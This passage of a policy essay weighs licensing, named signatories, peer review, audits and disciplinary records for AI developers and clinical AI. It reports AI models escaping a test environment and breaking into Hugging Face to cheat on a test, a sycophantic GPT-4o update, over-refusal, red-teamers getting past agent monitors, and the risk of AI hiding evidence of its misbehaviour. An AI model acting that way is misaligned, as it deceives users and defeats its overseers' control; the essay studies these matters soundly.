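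British finance has a stronger version. Since 2016, banks have had to name the senior manager responsible for each major part of the business. A regulator must approve each manager, and a written statement sets out their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. When TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018, many customers couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure a supplier was ready.

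This approach avoids the question of who counts as an AI engineer, and it makes someone with real authority responsible. But regulators have rarely fined individual managers under the scheme, and £81,620 isn't much for a senior banker. Having few signatories also makes the replacement problem worse, because the company needs to find only one willing person.

### Who would sign a frontier model's release?

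Suppose the law requires a company to submit a signed filing to a safety agency before releasing a frontier model. The chief executive could stop the release but probably couldn't judge the test results, and the head of safety testing, who could, might not have the power to stop it. It would make sense to require both signatures. The head of testing would sign the test report, and the chief executive couldn't sign the filing without that signed report.

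Nobody could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe. The signatures could instead cover narrower claims:

- The company ran the required tests on the version it is releasing, not an earlier one.
- The report includes the tests that the model failed.
- The public version has the same safeguards as the tested version.
- The signers saw the evidence and had enough time to examine it.

A tribunal could later check whether each of these was true, and whether a signer had lied or been careless.

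Suppose that on 20 February the head of testing finds that users can get around a safeguard against cyberattacks, and refuses to sign off on the release. The chief executive can overrule the refusal that afternoon if only company policy requires the signature. But if the law requires it, the company must delay the release while it either fixes and retests the safeguard or looks for a new head of testing.

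The rules would need to make it slow to replace a head of testing who refuses to sign a release. They could let the person who refused send the reasons to the agency, require the successor to answer them in writing, and require the agency to approve the successor. The power to refuse would come mostly from these rules and the ban on unsigned releases, and very little from an exam the head of testing had passed years earlier.

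Paying the head of testing largely in company shares could undermine the arrangement, because that person would lose money if a delay lowered the share price. Auditors can't own shares in the companies they audit, and a similar rule might make sense for heads of testing.

The company would also need new signatures after important changes. If it gives the model new tools in April or removes a safeguard, the February tests may no longer apply. Staff may also have used the model for months before the filing for public release, so to cover risks inside the company, the law would have to require a signature before internal use as well.

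### Whom would a licence protect?

The test for capture gives different results for the two approaches:

| Question | Licence for all commercial AI engineers | Named signatories for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm? | Yes for some medical tools; unclear that a lack of qualifications causes harm at frontier developers | Partly; the Volkswagen case shows that managers can ignore engineers, but it didn't involve AI |
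| Binds incumbents? | Only if today's engineers have to qualify too | Yes |
| Outsiders judge? | In part, under Sharma's plan | Yes, if an independent agency reviews the filings |
| Enforced after entry? | Depends on the board's budget | Yes, at each release |

Sharma takes the danger of capture seriously. The board would have equal numbers of practising and non-practising AI engineers, along with members of the public. The government would fund it properly, and a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards. These safeguards are better than those of most American licensing boards.

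Even so, one of Sharma's own examples shows how a licence could help incumbents. Sharma writes that if AI engineers decided that releasing highly capable models for anyone to download was against the public interest, Meta couldn't force its employees to do it. But many of the engineers deciding would work for companies that sell access to closed models and lose customers to free ones. The ban might be right, but outsiders would have good reason to doubt the motives behind it.

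Sharma also argues that licensing individuals is better for competition than licensing companies, because engineers could take their licences with them and start rival firms. That would help some founders. But licensing usually makes workers scarcer and more expensive, as Kleiner and Soltas found, and the largest AI companies can most easily afford to pay more. Licensing could also shut out self-taught engineers.

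Voluntary certification carries less of this risk, and some already exists. In 2025 ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, introduced a certificate in AI auditing for those with a recognised audit qualification. The International Association of Privacy Professionals has offered one in AI governance since 2024. Both are mainly for people who check or manage AI systems rather than train models.

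Such certificates can help a company choose an auditor, and may be nearly as useful as a licence for this. They do very little to help an engineer whose manager wants to skip the safety tests, because the manager can give the job to someone without a certificate. Only a compulsory licence prevents that, and the requirement could apply to a few signatories at each frontier developer rather than every programmer.

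## Could an AI system hold a licence or follow a professional code?

A licence could also go to the AI system instead of the people who build it. This idea is most developed in American medicine. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) suggested licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors and nurses. An earlier law article, *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, argued that a system should need a licence before it gives professional advice without supervision.

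The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently treats clinical AI as a medical device. That works for a program with one narrow job, such as flagging suspicious spots on a lung scan. It works less well for a general model that one company builds, another adapts and a third extends with tools, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the health policy institute Penn LDI's summary of the proposal.

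Under the proposal, a system would first take an "AI national board examination" for each task its developer wants it to do. It would then work under supervision at an accredited health system, in a kind of residency. The licence would specify which tasks the system may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Every year the developer would run updated tests on the system and report on its clinical performance. A board could demand changes, put the system on probation or revoke its licence.

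*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal, called this a clever thought experiment but warned that it would be hard to decide who is responsible for a system and to find regulators with enough expertise.

### Why passing an exam proves less

A medical exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know. It works fairly well for people because those who can answer the questions usually have the other abilities a doctor needs. Someone who knows the drugs for heart failure has nearly always spent years around patients and learned to notice when one of them is leaving something out. A language model can learn the same answers from text without that experience, and its training text may include the exam questions.

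To test whether high scores on medical questions hold up, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". A model that works out the answer should still do well, but the accuracy of six models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points. Doctors might find the new version harder too. The models that reasoned at length before answering lost the least, so newer models may have less of this problem.

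An exam also doesn't involve a patient. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

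When given the whole scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35 percent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 45 percent of the time, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and when a model offered several possibilities, they often picked the wrong one. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

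All three models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. But the old models already named conditions well when they had the facts, so medical knowledge wasn't the main problem. A newer model would change the result if it were better at getting those facts from people and explaining what to do. Nobody seems to have rerun the trial with current models, so we don't know how much of the gap remains.

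Some evidence suggests that interviewing is still difficult for models. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The strongest model built for medicine scored 27 points below the trainees on objective measures, though general-purpose models may have done better. The best models beat the experts on diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment but were worse at interviewing. A licensing exam for AI would therefore need to test how a system deals with ordinary users, using cases its developer hasn't seen.

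### Utah's version of a residency

Utah has the closest thing to a trial of the supervised stage. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one company's product for up to a year, and extend that twice, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. These agreements are not licences, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the office can end one at any time.

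Nolla Health's system began prescribing acne treatments on 5 October 2026. Patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, provide basic health information and upload photos of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. It must turn away children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne, or pass them to a doctor.

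Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that supervision loosens as the system treats more patients. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before it goes out. Doctors then check each prescription afterwards until the 500th patient, and only a weekly sample after that. The state's own description differs slightly, requiring two doctors to approve each early prescription and a monthly check of at least 10 percent of prescriptions in the last stage. To leave the first stage, the system must agree with doctors at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a case where its rules required it to stop.

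A human resident trains for at least three years, while a busy dermatologist could see 100 patients in a week. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the resident has to learn a whole specialty and Nolla's system treats one mild condition. Still, 100 patients are too few to reveal a rare mistake. If a system makes a serious error with 1 patient in 500, the chance that it makes none in the first 100 is:

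(499 ÷ 500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

After 500 patients, there is still a 37 percent chance that nobody has seen the error. Nolla's chief medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Testing that many would probably expose such an error, but only if the cases resembled real patients and someone knew the right answers.

### What Doctronic's results show

Nolla's pilot began only in October. Doctronic has more results. Its system has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions in Utah since January. It covers 191 drugs and is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose.

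Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months, when doctors checked every decision. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For 97 percent of them, either the first doctor or a second one thought renewal was appropriate. The system passed the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers judged about a third of those referrals overcautious.

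The review process behind the 97 percent figure favoured a high score. A second doctor looked at a recommendation only when the first had not approved it, so the second opinion could only raise the score. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

A bigger problem is that the reviewers judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention dizziness and the system didn't ask, the doctor reading the file could easily approve the same unsafe renewal. Bean and colleagues found this kind of failure, and comparing the system's decisions with a doctor's reading of the same file can't detect it. The American College of Physicians (ACP) makes the related point that a refill request may be a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

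High agreement targets can also cause problems. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs in another Utah pilot, must reach more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. But doctors often disagree. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, reported that doctors agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as with one another. If two good doctors agree on 93 percent of cases, a third would probably fail a 98 percent test. A system could pass it by handling only easy cases, or because reviewers had got used to clicking "approve".

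After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total before it could apply for lighter supervision. The state has since raised this to 250 within each group of drugs, which makes sense because good decisions about one kind of drug are weak evidence about another.

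### Doctors object

Utah's medical board learned about Doctronic's pilot only after it had begun. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

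The doctors may have been protecting patients, but they also have a financial interest in who may renew prescriptions, as did the North Carolina dentists who objected to cheap teeth whitening. The state office isn't neutral either, since one of its official goals is to foster innovation. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they chose Utah partly because it was friendly to technology. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the doctors can contribute what they know but can't veto a competitor.

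Federal regulators have mostly not intervened. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to act in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe without human approval.

### How an AI licensee differs from a doctor

A doctor changes little in the month after passing an exam, but a company can change an AI system overnight. After reviewers found Doctronic's system too cautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well improve it, but the agreement rates would then describe an older version. A licence would have to specify a version and which changes require new tests. This gets harder if the licence goes to the base model and hospitals then adapt it, as CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What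 about medical licenses instead?* describes.

Copies of a system also share its faults. Human doctors make different mistakes, so a patient can often get a useful second opinion. If a system with an error rate of 1 in 500 treats 100,000 people, it will harm about 200 of them, probably all in similar circumstances. Asking another copy won't help. But the company can correct every copy at once, while a medical board has to retrain doctors one at a time.

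A doctor may behave well partly out of fear of losing their livelihood, which an AI system doesn't have. *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* concludes that professional discipline in its present form suits AI badly because sanctions are unlikely to change how a system behaves. The threat of sanctions has to influence the company instead, since it loses money when its product is off the market.

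But this also makes it easier to act quickly. Medical boards hesitate to end a colleague's career, and doctors are entitled to a hearing. In Utah's acne pilot and similar ones, a company must report a severe injury within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to checking every prescription. Nobody's career is at stake, and the company has no legal right to stay in the programme. A permanent licence might weaken this advantage, because a company would have more to defend in court.

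Somebody else also has to pay when the system harms a patient. Bressman and colleagues would make the supervising doctor and the hospital liable for high-risk tasks, and the developer liable where the system works more independently. In Utah, each prescription goes out under a licensed doctor's name, and the company, Nolla, must insure itself or set money aside for claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also stops the company from using its terms of service to escape liability.

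Those rules help injured patients get compensation, but as supervision loosens, a doctor's name on a prescription becomes weaker evidence that the doctor reviewed it. An engineer who seals a bridge design has to have directed the work, while a doctor whose name is on 10,000 prescriptions may have read only 1,000 of them.

### Codes of conduct for models

Licensed doctors also follow a code of ethics. The nearest equivalents for AI are documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

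Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then to adjust for the differences between Claude and a person. Its examples of good professional conduct include doing careful work when nobody will check it, admitting mistakes, and not deceiving third parties for a client. It also acknowledges that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and that Claude isn't paid and can't quit as a human employee can.

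The first Model Spec was more cautious about the professions. It said that models should provide information on legal, medical and financial questions without giving "regulated advice", and suggest seeing a professional where appropriate. These limits resemble those on what a nurse may do without a doctor.

Codes for AI systems have a big advantage over human ones because developers can train a model on the document. By contrast, McNamara and colleagues found no sign that showing engineers the ACM's code changed their decisions. Developers can also put a model through thousands of dilemmas, which no ethics committee could do with its members.

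But training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow its rules. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad ideas, although the Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after users complained, and admitted that its tests before release hadn't specifically measured sycophancy.

Outside researchers have begun to measure whether AI models follow their developers' published rules. In SpecEval (2025), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from those rules. They used each developer's own models as judges, reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy that company's judge. Compliance differed by up to 20 percent between developers. Because companies write their own rules, a developer with vague or easy rules could score well.

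Jifan Zhang and colleagues looked for places where the rules fail. In 2025 they generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as being helpful to a business and being fair to its customers, and gave them to 12 models. Where the models disagreed most, OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often as usual. The AI models judging the answers often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. The method is somewhat like the one American psychologists used for their 1953 code, when they collected awkward cases from members before writing the rules. It would be just as useful for revising a model's code.

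Enforcement is weak when an AI company writes the code for its own model, because the company also trains the model, decides whether a violation matters and can rewrite the code at any time. No tribunal hears complaints from users. Anthropic's constitution also exempts some models that the company trains for specialised uses. An ethics code that a hospital wrote for its own doctors would have similar weaknesses, but those doctors would also answer to a licensing board.

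### Laws against posing as a doctor

Since January 2026, California has banned AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice, and the state's licensing boards can enforce the ban. Utah requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI in a regulated occupation.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with one of the first laws to prohibit the use of AI in therapeutic decision-making, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling. The state's social workers' association supported the law, which protects patients from bad therapy and the association's members from a cheap competitor.

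California's approach is closer to protecting a title, while Illinois's is closer to licensing. A ban on posing as a doctor is easier to justify because it removes a false claim and leaves people free to use the product. But it does nothing about bad advice from a chatbot that doesn't pose as a doctor. Utah's rules protect a patient who wants an acne prescription from Nolla's system, but not someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain.

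## Can AI companies be checked by peers and outside auditors?

A company that writes the rules for its own AI model could still let someone else check its work. American hospitals do something similar. When a patient dies unexpectedly after an operation, other doctors there may review what the surgeon did.

### How hospital peer review works

Weiss and Richman describe a typical peer review of a surgeon in *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*. Nurses, safety experts and lawyers help, but a committee of doctors judges whether the surgeon's care fell far below what is usual in the area. The committee may also look for other causes, such as confusing labels on two drugs. It can drop the case or recommend that the hospital end the surgeon's "privileges", or permission to treat patients there. A surgeon who loses them keeps the licence but may have nowhere to operate. Hospitals must have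 peer review to receive money from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, but their procedures vary widely.

The committee relies on the surgeon to explain what happened, but admitting a mistake could help the patient's lawyer. State laws therefore generally keep the committee's records out of malpractice cases. The patient can still sue, using the medical notes and other witnesses, but the patient and other hospitals may never learn what the committee concluded. Weiss and Richman report that peer review has a disappointing record of improving care, partly because the privacy that encourages candour also stops lessons from spreading.

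Reviewers have reasons to be lenient, since they are unpaid and may be judging a friend or a colleague who sends them patients. They can also be too harsh, and the best-known example is *Patrick v. Burget* (1988).

Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a town with one hospital. Most of the hospital's doctors belonged to the Astoria Clinic. Patrick had worked there but turned down a partnership and opened a competing practice. After that, clinic doctors sent patients to surgeons as far as 50 miles away rather than to Patrick. In 1981 a clinic surgeon asked the hospital to review Patrick's privileges, and another clinic doctor chaired the committee that heard the case. Patrick resigned before the committee decided and sued under competition law. The jury awarded him $650,000, which the judge tripled, as the law requires.

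An appeals court found substantial evidence that the reviewers had acted in bad faith. It still threw out the award, because Oregon required hospitals to have peer review and the court thought this gave the reviewers the state's own immunity. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, since no state official supervised the hospital's decisions. Weiss and Richman report that the Oregon case ended in a $2.2 million settlement. The Court later applied the same rule to North Carolina's dentists.

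The lawsuit made doctors afraid to serve on these committees. In 1986, while the case was still on appeal, Congress protected reviewers from damages if they reasonably believed they were improving care, tried to establish the facts and gave the accused doctor a fair hearing. The law's model for a fair hearing keeps the doctor's direct competitors off the panel. AI companies would find that condition hard to meet, because most of the people who best understand a frontier developer's work are employed by its rivals.

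### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and the immediate harm was limited.

No law required OpenAI to disclose this, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). California and New York make large developers report critical incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.

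OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August. Fortune (2026) noted that a 91-page outside analysis came out the same day from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say the three of them worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

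In July, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, this included complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and the chance to run the models and try to reproduce what they did. Three people probably couldn't do all of that in six days. They also studied what the AI agents did, so the managers' role remains an open question. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the incident. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can subpoena documents and witnesses to settle a question like that, while METR can only request them.

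### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord with four commitments with President Trump. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates for these commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists all the deadlines.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
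| An internal team to monitor model safety | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to review compliance | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies can hire their auditors a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. An auditor that starts work in January might well help write the standards, and would then be checking its own work. The auditors also have no deadline.

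The accord has no penalties, so a company that hasn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day faces no consequence under it except embarrassment. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text does mention future "laws or regulations" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), which may give the companies some reason to comply, though fear of legislation also produced the accountants' lenient peer reviews.

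### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already tried something closer to peer review. In the summer of 2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August.

Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more likely to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer but got more answers wrong.

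Both companies published findings that made their own models look worse than the other's in some respects, so the exchange was neither a whitewash nor an attack. But it happened only once, with little at stake. The accountants' rules barred two firms from reviewing each other, because each could go easy on the other, hoping for the same treatment. Rivalry could also have ended the exchange. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said OpenAI could still use them for safety tests.

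A rival can test a released model much as any customer could, but it learns very little about how the company supervises unreleased models. The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has had more inside access. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October, researchers from METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* report that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. These may be the most useful results of outside review so far, because a company can fix a weakness once it knows about it.

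METR also checks what companies write about themselves. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of one of Anthropic's risk reports, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey whose sample size and questions made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

Anthropic then gave METR more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October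 2025, though the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to tell readers when redactions mattered to its findings, and without that right nobody outside the two organizations would have known how much was missing.

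METR also compared the private version of Anthropic's August risk report with the public one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its best estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

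Nobody can measure a speed-up to two decimal places, so a reported 1.97 might really be 2 or more. The public sentence could be literally true, but it gave readers the impression that Anthropic was safely below a level it might already have reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe at the time, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders could find the discrepancy only by reading both versions, which is a good reason to let them see the private one.

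### How AI audits compare with financial audits

METR's reviews are the most thorough outside checks AI companies have had. But both these reviews and the audits that companies promised under the accord differ from a financial audit in almost every respect.

| | Financial audit of a US public company | METR's 2026 reviews | Audits under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the auditor? | Independent directors appoint; the company pays | The developer agrees to the review; METR's donors pay | The developer appoints and presumably pays |
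| What is the standard? | Shared accounting and auditing rules | METR's judgement, often of the company's own claims | Each company's internal standards |
| What can the auditor see? | Enough to support an opinion, or no opinion | Whatever the developer agrees to show | No common terms announced |
| What does the public see? | The accounts and the opinion | A report that the developer may redact | No date set for a public report |
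| Who inspects the auditor? | The PCAOB | No regulator | No regulator |

The power to choose an auditor matters most when the company can choose more than once. Suppose a model is risky and each of three auditors would still pass it 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. A company that quietly asks all three has a good chance of getting at least one clean report:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

An American public company that changes its auditor must disclose the change and any serious disagreements with the former auditor. AI developers have no similar duty for safety audits, so outsiders might never learn that a developer changed auditors or disagreed with one.

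METR avoids the conflict that Arthur Andersen had with Enron because it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, though it does accept a lot of free use of their models. It also depends on the companies for access, so one that dislikes a review can decline the next. So far that hasn't happened with Anthropic, which let METR in for eleven weeks after the critical review in May. But companies that invite METR in may be the ones with the least to hide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the other two signatories, Nvidia and SpaceX, did not take part.

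The lack of a common standard may be harder to fix. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration relied partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether a company had passed a threshold of twice its earlier rate. Accountants disagree too, but they have detailed rules about when a sale counts as revenue.

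Financial auditors can also check evidence that the client doesn't control, for example by asking a bank whether the client's money is there. AI auditors get nearly everything from the developer, and METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not work against a company trying to game the review. The Hugging Face case was unusual because the victim had its own records and had reported the attack before it knew whose models were responsible. METR has also warned that AI systems could start hiding evidence of their own misbehaviour, in which case even an honest company might hand over false logs.

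Nobody outside METR inspects its work as the PCAOB inspects audit firms. METR publishes its policy on conflicts of interest, and in August it disclosed two security incidents of its own. Many people qualified to do this work have worked at the companies under review. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. The PCAOB also has inspectors who used to work at the firms it inspects, but it can fine an auditor who cheats.

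### Why companies want secrecy

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because rivals could copy the method if a report explained how AI was speeding up one company's research, and faster progress is what METR was worried about. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

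Developers also have security reasons for limiting what they share with outsiders. A detailed description of how a company monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring, and each outsider who has the description could leak it. In one of METR's own incidents, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

A company that lets investigators record its mistakes may also be helping the people who sue it. OpenAI, for example, faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. Hospitals solve this problem by keeping peer review secret. Aviation's approach would work better for AI incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the cause of a crash, but federal law bars their use in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still use the underlying facts, and other airlines can learn from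 the mistake.

Critics want someone besides the company to decide what stays secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full version and supports a call to subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress could then judge whether the redactions were justified without rivals seeing the evidence, provided nobody leaked it.

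Readers of AI audits need to see the evidence more than readers of financial audits do. Investors read a short opinion and never see the files behind it, but they know roughly what the opinion means because every auditor follows the same rules, and a regulator can read the files. AI audits have neither safeguard yet. In this case, METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

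### Critics who sell audits

Some critics of the accord would profit from a stricter one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit an AI company, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and suggests accreditation as one way to show that an auditor is competent.

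The criticism is right whoever makes it, but if accreditation became compulsory, Schellman would gain customers, and a research nonprofit like METR might have to stop reviewing or spend money to qualify. The AICPA, which ran the accountants' peer reviews, is also entering the market. It works with a company called AIUC to offer a combined examination of a business's controls and its AI agents, with technical tests every quarter. METR gains influence when companies open up to reviewers, but it doesn't charge them for reviews.

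Desai warns that an auditor who helped design a company's safety controls may not judge them objectively, and proposes that auditors disclose such relationships and explain how they manage them. After Enron, Congress went further and banned auditors from designing accounting systems for the companies they audit. Audit firms would lose some consulting work under a similar ban for AI, so supporting it would be better evidence that they care about the public than supporting accreditation.

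## Would disciplinary records work for AI developers and their systems?

An audit covers one company over one period, but a disciplinary record lasts longer, so a regulator or customer can see whether a problem has happened before. The United States keeps a large public record of stockbrokers and a large record of doctors that patients can't read. Both have existed long enough to show how such records fail.

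### A record that patients can't read

The National Practitioner Data Bank opened in September 1990. Hospitals and state boards must report certain sanctions against doctors, and insurers must report every malpractice payment they make on a doctor's behalf. Hospitals must check the record when they appoint a doctor and at least every two years afterwards, according to *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2019-2021* (Wolfe and Oshel, 2023).

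The case for such a record is that a few doctors do much of the damage. In Illinois, the 2.37 percent of doctors with two or more paid malpractice claims accounted for 53 percent of all payouts. Some of that is bad luck, because even if every doctor ran the same risk, a few would still have two claims. For chance alone to give 2.37 percent of doctors two or more, there would have to be about 0.235 claims per doctor. If claims were about the same size, the unlucky group's share of payouts would be:

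1 − e^(−0.235) ≈ 21%

The actual share was two and a half times as large. Surgeons get sued more than most doctors, which explains part of the difference, but past claims probably help a hospital predict future ones.

Hospitals must report to the Data Bank when they restrict a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days or when a doctor resigns during an investigation. They can avoid reporting by asking the doctor to leave before they open an investigation. Three Dallas hospitals asked the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch to leave after learning what he was doing to patients. Duntsch maimed or killed dozens of people in about fourteen months. Malpractice payments can also go unreported. If a patient drops the doctor from a lawsuit and settles with the hospital alone, the insurer has no payment to report under the doctor's name.

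Many medical boards don't read the record either. For $2.50 per doctor per year, a board can get an alert within 24 hours of any new entry. California would pay about $381,000 a year to cover its 152,450 doctors. Wolfe and Oshel found that in 2022 the boards of 29 states had signed up no doctors. By the end of 2021, 9,286 doctors had five or more malpractice payouts, and three-quarters had never faced any board action.

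Wolfe and Oshel's organisation, Public Citizen, wants Congress to let patients search the Data Bank. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, told The Hospitalist (2023) that patients would struggle to interpret its entries, which have almost no context. A good obstetrician might have two payouts after thirty years of difficult births. This is a reasonable worry about patients, but it doesn't excuse the boards, which have the power to ask for the missing context.

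### A record that anyone can read

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for brokerage firms, runs a free website called BrokerCheck. It shows where a broker has worked and lists customer complaints, including unproven ones, along with settlements, firings and penalties.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to study financial advisers registered with FINRA. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

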